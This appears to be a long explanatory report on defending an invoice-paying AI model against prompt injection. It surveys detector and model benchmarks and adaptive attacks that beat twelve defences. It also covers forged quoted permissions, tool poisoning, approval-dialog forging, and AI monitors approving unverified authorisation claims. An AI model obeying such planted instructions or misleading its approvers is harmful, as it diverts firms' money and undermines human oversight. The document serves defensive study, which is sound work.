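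The detectors had a different problem, which was poorly set thresholds for flagging a text. Developers often report a figure called AUC, which measures how reliably a detector scores contaminated texts higher than clean ones. Attention Tracker had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on both benchmarks, yet it missed 69% of the contaminated exam questions because its threshold was too high. PromptGuard had a respectable AUC of 0.92 on the language exercises and caught every attack, but it also flagged 89% of the clean texts. A firm that used it to filter the accounts mailbox might block about nine in ten legitimate invoices.

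Jia and colleagues then adapted their attacks to Attention Tracker. Against the mildest version, the detector missed 66% of the contaminated language exercises and all of the contaminated exam questions. Every text that got past the detector also made the model obey, so the attacker didn't have to give up control of the model to evade detection.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Later in 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell models that need such defences. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get answers the developer has forbidden.

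For each defence, the researchers followed its developers' own test procedure but added a stronger attacker. Their automated attacks ran with ample computing power and revised each attempt based on earlier results. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

A standard list of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. The classifiers PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector let through more than 90% of attacks, and PIGuard, another classifier, let through 71%.

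Keeping a secret from the attacker didn't help much either. The automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. It beat DataSentinel in every case. Both jailbreak defences failed at least 98% of the time.

The human contestants did better than the automated attacker, despite having less information. The researchers compared the two on a selection of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them. If a firm's supplier has tested a product only with automated attacks, human attackers may still find weaknesses that the tests missed.

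In these tests, the automated attacker saw each classifier's score and verdict after every attempt, whereas a stranger who emails a firm may never learn why his message failed. He can often get the same feedback by buying the product, but not if the firm has trained its own filter and keeps it private. The models behind the defences are also older than those on sale in late 2026. Each defence was tested on its own benchmark, so the percentages don't rank the defences, and PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is safer than MELON.

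Nasr and colleagues also deliberately ignored cost, because they wanted to know whether anyone could beat each defence. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within 24 hours. That is the right standard for a defence that claims to stop all attacks. A small firm has reason to consider cost too, because a thief after one 4,800-pound invoice is unlikely to rent a cluster for a day. But he might if he can send the finished email to thousands of firms that use the same assistant.

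### Why fixed lists of attacks misled

The attack success rate on a fixed list is an average over the attacks on that list. If a defence stops 99 of 100 attacks, its developers report a success rate of 1%, which is correct for an attacker who picks from the list at random. But an attacker who discovers the one that works will use it every time, with a success rate close to 100%.

Lists also go out of date, which makes new defences look stronger than they are. Attacks are usually added to a public list because they worked on an earlier model. Developers then build and train defences using those attacks or similar ones, and test the defences on the same list. A good score may therefore show only that a defence works against attacks it was built to stop. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with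 new attacks.

StruQ scored badly in Jia and colleagues' test even against an optimised attack that nobody had adapted to it, because the test used more varied tasks. StruQ's developers had also tested it against optimised attacks, but mostly with one command. A broader test would have revealed much of the weakness without an adapted attack.

Engineers working on image recognition had already found that training a model on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained, and then only against the kinds of attack they generated. Language is harder to cover because an attacker can write anything in an email, whereas image researchers usually limit how much an attacker may alter each pixel.

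Classifiers may also be unable to tell some injections from legitimate mail, even with better training. Many of the successful injections in the study by Nasr and colleagues looked like ordinary business text, with no obvious attempt to override the user. A classifier that flagged them would also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail. The adaptive attacks still succeeded when several guardrails were combined.

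### What the newer models achieve

Model developers publish their own injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. In the late 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues are probably mistaken in saying that these figures come from coding environments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and Anthropic lists a Gray Swan benchmark under tool use, separately from its coding tests.

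The figures for repeated attempts matter most for an assistant that reads email, whichever setting they came from, because an attacker can keep sending emails after earlier ones fail. Opus 4.5 still resisted attacks better than its competitors of the time, some of which had attack success rates as high as 92%.

Anthropic has since replaced that benchmark because its models had nearly reached the top score, according to TechFeed. It developed the new one with Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and the US. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and using graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks chosen to work in many settings. Schneier (2026) reproduces the results for Opus 5 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The table lists some of them alongside earlier figures.

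| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, new benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, new benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, new benchmark | not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, new benchmark | not given | 20.0% within 15 |

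The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released about two months apart. Between the two, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds. That is real progress, though 15 attempts still gave an attacker ten times the chance that one did. The 4.7% and 0.2% figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly. If the 1,130 attacks are a fixed list, as TechFeed's description suggests, the test covers only those attacks, however good the list is. Anthropic also helped to build the benchmark and published the comparison, so the reported gap between its models and its competitors' deserves some caution.

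Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure only to 57.1%. If the firm's assistant pays invoices by clicking through the bank's website, the firm can't use the coding result to judge its risk.

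The same kind of safeguards worked far better in a browser. They reduced the success rate of single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result is for Anthropic's own software, so a firm that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the same protection.

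Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model Anthropic intends for quick, repetitive work, may be a likelier choice for paying invoices. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was again in work on a graphical screen.

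OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. Its card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Anthropic's chart, and that model is no longer OpenAI's best. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Whether training can solve the problem

Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The test results support him, and such resistance is worth paying for. Suppose a thief emails 100,000 firms once each, and his attack works as often as those in the new Gray Swan benchmark. He would hijack 500 assistants if the firms used Opus 4.8 and 200 if they used Opus 5, so updating the model would by itself protect 300 firms from the theft.

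But at 4,800 pounds a payment, the remaining 200 would still earn him 960,000 pounds. Halving the success rate again would halve his income, but he could make up for that by sending twice as many emails. To rule out the theft, a firm needs a bound, meaning a limit on the damage that holds whatever the attacker writes.

Testing can't supply such a bound. If no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the true success rate is probably below about 2.3%, but only for scenarios drawn at random from the same source, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. Nasr and colleagues say that even the best experiment can only fail to prove that a defence is broken. Narisetty and colleagues agree that trained resistance gives no guarantee but still consider it useful as one layer among several.

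In December 2025, OpenAI described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic reported a 1% success rate for attacks on its browser agent and still considered that a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Opus 5's later results may justify more optimism about how rare successful attacks can become, but they don't justify relying on a model's resistance alone to control where a company's money goes.

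In these injection tests, an attack succeeds when the model obeys a planted command, so they don't cover an email that contains only the attacker's new bank details. DataSentinel would not flag this email because its guard would still repeat the secret key. MELON would also miss it, because its second run, which only summarises the email, would make no payment to match the one in the first run. To catch the email, the firm has to find out where the account number came from.

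## Checking where inputs come from

The software that fetches an email can record its origin before any model reads it. If that record stays attached to an account number from the email, the payment program can refuse to send money to an account number a stranger supplied, however honest the email looks. This works even if nobody recognises the attack. But the record has to stay attached through everything the assistant does with the email, and it shows only where a claim came from, not whether it is true.

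### Provenance labels

The program that brings data into the system should assign the provenance label, because it has direct evidence of the route the data took. In the firm's case, the program that reads the accounts mailbox labels everything it fetches "outside". The program that queries the supplier file labels its results "firm's records", and the login page labels the owner's typed request "owner". The assistant's model should have no part in labelling, since an email that can steer the model could also steer its choice of label.

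The label that records an input's origin has to be somewhere the attacker can't write, such as a table that ordinary software keeps beside the data. If the only evidence of origin is in the text, the attacker can forge it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this on an email assistant whose user had asked for a read-only task, such as a summary. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message and revised them when they failed, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails.

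The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message in which the user gave permission. The assistant treated the quotation as the user's own instruction. A label from the mail software would have shown that the whole thread, including the quotation, came from outside.

Developers can also copy the label into the prompt as a warning to the model, which helps. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) studied attacks in which one AI agent persuades another to install a malicious tool. One of the agents placed a warning that the sender was untrusted above such messages, and its model refused the attack in all 20 runs. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs. In another test, where the malicious tool was already installed, a warning on tools cut the attack's success rate from 95% to zero.

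Han picked the attack and model for which the agents differed most, and didn't adapt the attack to the warnings, so the benefit may well be smaller elsewhere. The warning also works only if the model follows it, so the payment program should read the label from the table, not the prompt.

### Combining data from several sources

Software also needs a rule for data made from other data. The safe rule is that the result takes the lowest trust of its parts:

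*trust of the result = min(trust of part 1, trust of part 2, …)*

Suppose "outside" counts as 0, "firm's records" as 1 and "owner" as 2. A payment order that combines the owner's request (2), the supplier's name from the file (1) and an account number from the email (0) has a trust of 0, the lowest of the three. Any rule that gave a higher result would let an attacker raise the trust of his account number by getting the assistant to combine it with more trusted data. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that enforce labels when an agent acts, follow the same principle.

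If the firm applied this rule only to whole payments, it would hold every invoice, because every invoice comes from outside. The software can instead label each field, and the payment program can set a separate requirement for each one.

| Field | Where it came from | Label | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pay | The owner's typed request | Owner | Owner | Passes |
| Amount | The invoice | Outside | Outside is acceptable up to the amount of the order | Passes |
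| Account to be paid | The attacker's email | Outside | Firm's records | Held |

A language model complicates the labelling, because software can't reliably determine which words in the model's input influenced which words in its output. After the assistant reads an outside email, cautious software has to label everything the assistant writes "outside", including its summaries and tool calls. The label also has to stay on any note the assistant saves and reads again next week. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that an agent can act on a false premise in its memory long after the original source is gone.

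Under this rule, reading one email lowers the trust of everything the assistant produces until someone starts a new session. The labels would be nearly useless for an assistant that reads email all day, unless another component reads the email instead.

### Signed instructions and tool descriptions

When an instruction passes between programs or companies, the receiver needs evidence of its origin that travels with the text, which a digital signature provides. The signer's software computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the text, and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

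Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply signatures to the instructions that an agent receives and to those it derives from them. Each signature covers the text, an identifier, the parent instruction and a policy that lists what the instruction may touch:

*signature = Sign(hash(text, identifier, parent, policy, metadata), private key)*

When the agent splits the owner's request into smaller steps, each step carries the original request and its signature. A step may use a resource only if its parent step, the tool and the organisation all allow it, and a ban by any of them applies to every later step. If the owner's policy forbids changes to the supplier file, the system blocks them even when an email persuades the agent to attempt one. The system also numbers each state of the agent's memory, so an attacker can't reuse an old signed request.

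But the agent signs these smaller steps with its own key. If the attacker's email leads the model to write an instruction to pay the new account, the software signs it like any other. The owner's policy allows payments, so the instruction passes unless the policy also lists the permitted accounts. Rajagopalan and Rao suggest using a language model to score how far each step has drifted from the original request, but that model would be judging text the attacker had influenced. They report detecting every attack in a test covering six categories, with no false alarms, but they ran the test themselves, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends.

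*A2AS* (2025) proposes attaching a hash to the user's prompt, so that software can reject a prompt that someone has altered on its way to the model. The hash has to depend on a secret, or an attacker could alter the prompt and compute a matching hash. In *Prompt Fencing* (2025), a gateway checks the signature on each segment of a prompt before the model reads it, and then relies on the model to respect the boundaries between segments. An attacker without the keys can't forge a signature that passes the gateway's check, but can still write text that makes the model ignore the boundaries.

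Tool descriptions need protection too, because the agent's software puts them in the prompt so the model can choose among the tools. Han describes an attack called tool poisoning, in which somebody hides instructions in a description. The model reads these instructions in every session, but the user never sees them. A firm can guard against later changes by pinning the description. Its software stores a hash of the version a person approved, compares it with the current version's hash each time the agent starts, and blocks the tool if they differ.

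Signing and pinning protect against different changes. If an attacker breaks into the publisher's systems and signs a malicious update, the signature will be valid, but the pin will reveal the change. Neither helps if the description was already malicious when the firm approved it, or if the publisher changes what the tool does without changing the description. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers route access to outside tools through directories of vetted tools, and that firms can test any other tool in a sandbox before giving it real data.

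*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) extends signing to individual tool calls. Before a tool runs, software writes a manifest describing the call, checks it against a policy, signs it, verifies the signature and logs the result. The software does not sign a manifest that has expired or breaks the policy. This prevents a call from changing between approval and execution, but it does not correct an account number that was already wrong in the manifest.

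A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the message is true or that acting on it is wise. If the supplier's mail server signs its outgoing mail, the firm can check the signature to detect an attacker who merely forged the sender's address. That check won't catch an attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox, because the server signs his email too.

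### Keeping the reader away from the tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant's work between two models. The privileged model has the tools and takes requests from the user. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs between them and makes sure that the privileged model never sees the text. The firm could pay an invoice this way:

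1. The owner asks for this month's invoices to be paid, and the privileged model requests the new emails.
2. The controller fetches an email, stores it as $EMAIL1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks which supplier $EMAIL1 is from and what amount is due.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and checks the form of its answers. The supplier must be on the firm's list, and the amount must be a number.
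5. The privileged model writes the payment order, using the checked answers or the names of variables that hold them. The controller fills in the values and sends the order.

The quarantined model may well try to obey a hidden command in the email, but it has no tools to carry it out. It could otherwise pass the command on to the privileged model, so the controller restricts its answers to fixed types. If the firm has eight suppliers, the attacker can choose among eight answers, none of which is an instruction. Free text, such as a summary, stays in a variable that the controller can show to the owner but never to the privileged model.

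This design prevents the email from choosing the assistant's actions, but the email can still supply a false value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example from Google DeepMind researchers. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model sends the document there without ever reading the attacker's text. The invoice thief doesn't even need to deceive the quarantined model, because if it correctly extracts the account number from the email, it returns the thief's.

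That is why the dual-model pattern needs labels. The controller can record that the account number came from $EMAIL1 and give it the same low trust as that email. The privileged model's plan keeps its high trust because it depends only on the owner's request. The label on one email no longer spreads to the whole session.

The pattern also takes a lot of work to build. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant more complicated and less pleasant to use. He was particularly worried that a developer adding a feature might accidentally pass outside text to the privileged model, which would waste the rest of the effort.

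### Other ways to stop text from choosing actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Each design achieves this by making the agent less flexible. The table lists the five designs other than Willison's.

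| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, though a malicious request could still pick a listed action | Anything not on the list, and any reaction to results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email | Changing the plan because of something it reads |
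| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about his own document | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and models without tools process outside text inside it | Falsify values that the program handles | Steps that nobody foresaw when writing the program |
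| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, which still uses the prompt | Replies that depend on the wording of the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that collects this month's invoices from a folder and emails them to an accounting department. In a careless design, one malicious file could make the agent send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can still get his own file wrongly included, but he could also get a file included by putting a real invoice in the folder.

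How much a pattern reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning ahead, because outside text should rarely decide which steps it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at the results of one query and decide to run another.

A fixed plan can also leave room for harmful actions. If an agent that tidies a user's files may only search for files and move them, an injection can still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, the invoice assistant will still pay the thief if its fixed plan takes the account number from the email rather than from the supplier file.

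These patterns limit what an injection can achieve even when it manipulates the model, which no filter in the previous section could do. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyze ten applications on paper and do not attack working systems, so implementation mistakes remain a separate risk.

### Comparing a message with an independent record

To find out whether a claim is true, the firm has to compare it with something the sender didn't write. For the invoice, this can be a short procedure:

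1. The payment program looks up the supplier in the supplier file and compares the account there with the one on the invoice.
2. If they match, it pays the account in the file.
3. If they differ, it holds the payment, and the owner calls the number on file.
4. If the supplier confirms the change, the owner enters the new account herself. The assistant can read the file but cannot edit it.

In the earlier example, a call of this kind reduced the risk of fraud from 5% to about 0.05%.

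The supplier's name still comes from the email, so an attacker can influence which supplier the firm pays. But the money can go only to an account the firm has already approved, so this doesn't help him unless he controls that account. An attacker who works for the supplier could also inflate the amount. To prevent that, the program needs to get the amount from a different record, such as the firm's own purchase order.

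The software should check other claims the same way. If someone claims by email that a manager has approved an expense, the software should ignore the claim and check the approvals database. The 19 attacks that got past SIEVE succeeded because there was no such record to check.

The supplier file may already contain a thief's account if a clerk once believed a forged email, so it should also record how and when somebody verified each account. A new supplier has no entry in the file, and the phone number on its first invoice can't be used to verify its account because a thief may have written the invoice. The owner could instead call a number from a contract signed in person or from a public company register.

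### Pasted text and missing labels

Willison conceded in 2023 that his pattern fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in a stranger's text. Provenance labels have the same weakness. If the owner pastes the attacker's email into her request, the login page labels the account number in that email "owner". A signature on her request is also valid, because she did send it.

Willison suggests that a language model could warn users about suspicious pasting. He is generally sceptical of using AI to catch injections, but makes an exception here because a false alarm takes only a moment of the user's time. Context minimisation deletes pasted text to limit what it can do later in a session, but only after the text has influenced the first step. Software could also mark pasted passages as "outside", although it can't tell whether the owner retyped a number from an email. The most dependable defence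 is to require the account number to match the supplier file, even when the owner supplies it. She may then have to confirm a legitimate change twice, which seems a minor inconvenience.

Unlabelled data create another gap. Han found that the agents in the study put no provenance labels on data from tools and memory. *Prompt Fencing* proposes giving older prompts "default trust levels" automatically, which makes it easy to add labels to an existing system. If the default is "trusted", though, an attacker can use any source the developers forgot to label, without having to forge a label.

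The software should treat a record as coming from outside unless someone has labelled it otherwise. This will be irritating at first, because the software will hold payments based on good records that nobody has labelled yet. But people will notice those errors and get them fixed. If the software instead trusts an outside record by mistake, the error may go unnoticed until the money is gone.

### How the word "unverified" gets lost

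Firms increasingly divide work among several agents. One may propose a payment, another summarise the case, and a third approve or refuse the payment. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens when one agent passes a claim to the next without the warning that was attached to it.

Hu wrote 40 requests that would be legitimate with verified authorisation and risky without it. One was to approve a $9,800 vendor invoice with no matching purchase order. Eleven language models acted as monitors and had to approve or refuse each request. Hu showed them each request in four versions: without any claim of authorisation, with a claim marked "UNVERIFIED" and attributed to another agent, with the bare claim "this action is authorized", and with the same claim marked "VERIFIED". The table gives approval rates for five of the monitors.

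| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The monitors treated unverified claims almost the same as verified ones. Some, such as Mistral-7B, approved nearly everything even with the warning.

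Ordinary processing often removed the warning, even without an attacker. Summarising models lost it in 10–13% of cases. Models that compressed notes for an agent's memory lost it in 36–90%, depending on the model. Hu then passed the requests through a summariser and a memory compressor before three of the monitors saw them. Approval of risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

Using a better summariser helped only partly. It preserved the wording of the warning 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to put the authorisation in the main clause and the caveat at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for two of the Qwen models, but made the smallest Qwen model tested more vulnerable and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests.

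Hu's experiment used mostly small open models and handwritten cases, so the rates may not carry over to the best current models. The warning also made the monitors reject 47% to 100% of safe requests before the handoffs, which suggests that it made them more cautious but no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, but did not build or test such a system. The firm's payment record could have a field called "account verified by phone" that only the owner can set to "yes". A summary that leaves out the phone call can't change the field. The payment program reads the field directly and treats an empty one as "no".

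### Legitimate requests also arrive as data

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating data from instructions cannot settle whether an action is appropriate. Their example is an emailed request for a travel refund, with a note that the department head has approved it. A defence that looks only for commands will miss the note if it is false, and a defence that stops outside text from influencing the agent will ignore the note even if it is true.

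One test of existing defences used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and in the other it made an ordinary request. Meta's two Prompt Guard classifiers barely distinguished the versions, with AUC scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers received only the email, which could not show what the user had authorised.

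Training against injections didn't help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, a standard Llama model wrongly sent a message in response to 54% of the emails claiming authority, and a version trained with SecAlign did so for 88%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have been based on the assumption that no outside text should lead to an action, which didn't fit an assistant that was allowed to act under some conditions.

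Even when an input's source is labelled correctly, the agent must still judge what that source may decide. In another test, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another that needed the user's consent, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit rule that outside messages needed the user's approval reduced this to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Permissions should therefore apply to a kind of action from a given source, not to everything in a message.

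Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer an impossibility argument. Suppose an agent receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. In one case the supplier really has, and in the other a thief wrote the email. If the agent observes the same thing in both cases, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It pays the thief with probability *p* and refuses the honest supplier with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other.

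The argument holds only while the two situations look identical, and a phone call to the number on file will usually tell them apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and list signatures, external records and questions to the user as ways to resolve the ambiguity. They also acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that every system will face such a pair of situations. They worry that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of claims, while each method of verification covers only some of them.

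For an assistant that only pays invoices, this concern is manageable. A payment depends on a few facts, such as the account, the amount and the order, and the firm can record each one. An assistant with broader duties will meet claims that no record covers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian imagine an email asking the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take his business elsewhere. The assistant can't check the client's state of mind against a database, so it has to leave the meeting unconfirmed or ask the user.

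## Showing a person the action that will really run

When an assistant cannot settle a claim from the firm's records, it can ask the owner. Agents usually ask through an approval dialog, a window that describes an action and waits for a yes or no. In many products the agent writes the description, so an email that manipulates the agent can also change what the owner reads.

### Approving a sentence

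Suppose the assistant has prepared a payment of 4,800 pounds to the thief's account, but the dialog reads "Pay this month's invoice from your usual supplier?" The owner remembers the work and clicks yes. Her answer is sensible given the question, but her click releases the order the assistant prepared, and the bank pays an account whose number she has never seen.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, put the fault in a formula. An ordinary dialog computes its description from a label, such as the text on a web page's button, and from the model's own words:

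*description = f(label, model's text)*

An attacker can influence both, so he succeeds whenever he can make a harmful action look harmless. Irshad and colleagues want software to use different material:

*description = g(true action, user's instruction)*

The "true action" here is the payee, amount and destination in the order that is about to go out.

In 2025, Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* showed that attackers can falsify coding agents' approval dialogs. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described several coding agents that displayed a misleading file name when they asked for permission. The vendors disagreed about whether they were responsible for fixing these flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, Anthropic classified Checkmarx's findings as informational and Microsoft closed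 Checkmarx's report without a fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed the flaw Wiz found, while Anthropic rejected Wiz's report.

### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures had this problem long before AI agents did. A signature covers the bytes of a file, but the signer reads whatever a program displays. If the program shows a contract for 1,000 pounds and the file contains one for 10,000, her signature is valid on a contract she has never read. Engineers therefore require the display to match the signed content, a property they call "what you see is what you sign". Weng (2026) notes in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that attacks on signed documents have repeatedly violated this property.

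Banks and makers of hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys to a person's cryptocurrency, can use a separate display to show the transaction that will really run. A protected chip sends the transaction details straight to the screen, so malware on the user's computer can't alter them on the way.

Weng applies the idea to agents and points out two differences. First, a hardware wallet has a trusted chip that supplies the explanation, so the explanation doesn't depend on the computer, which may be compromised. In an agent, the component that writes the explanation may be compromised, so the explanation has to come from somewhere else. Second, a wallet transaction is fairly easy to read once software has decoded it, but a coding agent acts through operating system commands, and even an expert may struggle to tell what one will do.

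### Weng's four conditions

Weng's name for the missing property is Consent Integrity. The attacker in Weng's analysis is a strong one. He controls the agent completely, including its tool calls, its summaries and whatever it prints on the screen, and he knows how the defence works. He does not control the mediator, a separate program that stands between the agent and every consequential action, much like Anderson's reference monitor. An approval has Consent Integrity under four conditions:

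1. *Rendering from the real action.* The mediator intercepts the action and derives the description from it. The agent's own summary may appear as well, but only as text clearly labelled untrusted.
2. *Faithfulness.* The description includes every fact that matters for security, even when the agent has disguised the command. For coding agents, Weng lists contact with other computers, running code from the internet, reading passwords or keys, deleting data irreversibly, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the agent's workspace.
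3. *A protected display.* The agent can't put a harmless window on top of the true one, or click yes itself.
4. *Binding.* The agent can't ask about one action and carry out another.

No mediator can fully meet the second condition, because no program can work out in advance what every other program will do. Weng therefore sets a weaker requirement, that the mediator show every relevant fact it can establish and mark any action it can't classify as "uninspectable" or high-risk. It must never let a harmful action through with a description that makes it look safe, a failure Weng calls a silent approval bypass.

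### The invoice on a screen the assistant cannot draw

In the firm's case, the payment service can be the mediator, provided the assistant has no other way to move money. An approval would go like this:

1. The assistant submits an order for 4,800 pounds with the account number from the thief's email. The service stores the order without sending it.
2. The service, not the assistant, displays the payee, the account number and the amount from the stored order.
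3. The owner answers in a session that the assistant can't open or control.
4. The service records her approval together with a hash of the exact order.
5. Just before releasing the money, the service computes the hash of the outgoing order and compares the two.

The last step is a simple test:

*send the order only if hash(outgoing order) = hash(approved order)*

The assistant therefore can't get approval for a payment to the supplier and then pay the thief. If the payee changes, the approval is void and the service has to ask again. The order should also carry a number that the service accepts only once, so that the assistant can't use one approval to pay the same invoice twice.

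The account number determines where the money goes, and the payee's name in the order may be just a label that the assistant copied from the email. If the service displays that label, the owner will see her supplier's name above the thief's account number. The service should look up the account number in the supplier file and display the name it finds there, or a notice that it found none.

That notice is important because few people remember their suppliers' account numbers. A screen showing only the supplier's name, the thief's account number and the amount would describe the order accurately, and the owner would probably still approve it. She would learn more from a line saying that the firm has never paid this account and that the number came from an email. The service can get the first fact from the supplier file and the second from the provenance label, so neither depends on what the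 assistant reports.

### What the prototype could and could not explain

Weng built part of the mediator, about 500 lines of code that analyse a coding agent's commands, write the description and bind the approval. The program strips out padding, undoes common disguises and reads any script that a command would run. It also tracks files the agent has downloaded so it can flag any later attempt to run them.

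Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, which other people had compiled for other purposes. The prototype flagged 90.0% of the commands, identifying a specific danger in 405 and marking 792 as uninspectable. The other 133 passed without a warning.

Those 133 cases varied in seriousness. In 85, the command wrote to a temporary folder, which the analyser classified as harmless. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that would become dangerous only if a later step used them, and eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 were real failures of the analysis, in which a familiar tool did something the analyser didn't recognise.

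Weng then ran the prototype on 28,798 examples of normal commands from a public help collection. It marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the program was missing from its trust list, which names the tools that may run without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing wrong. Only 4.1% of the commands ran without a prompt. Some of the others warranted one because they deleted files or needed special privileges, but a developer using this prototype would have to answer prompts very often.

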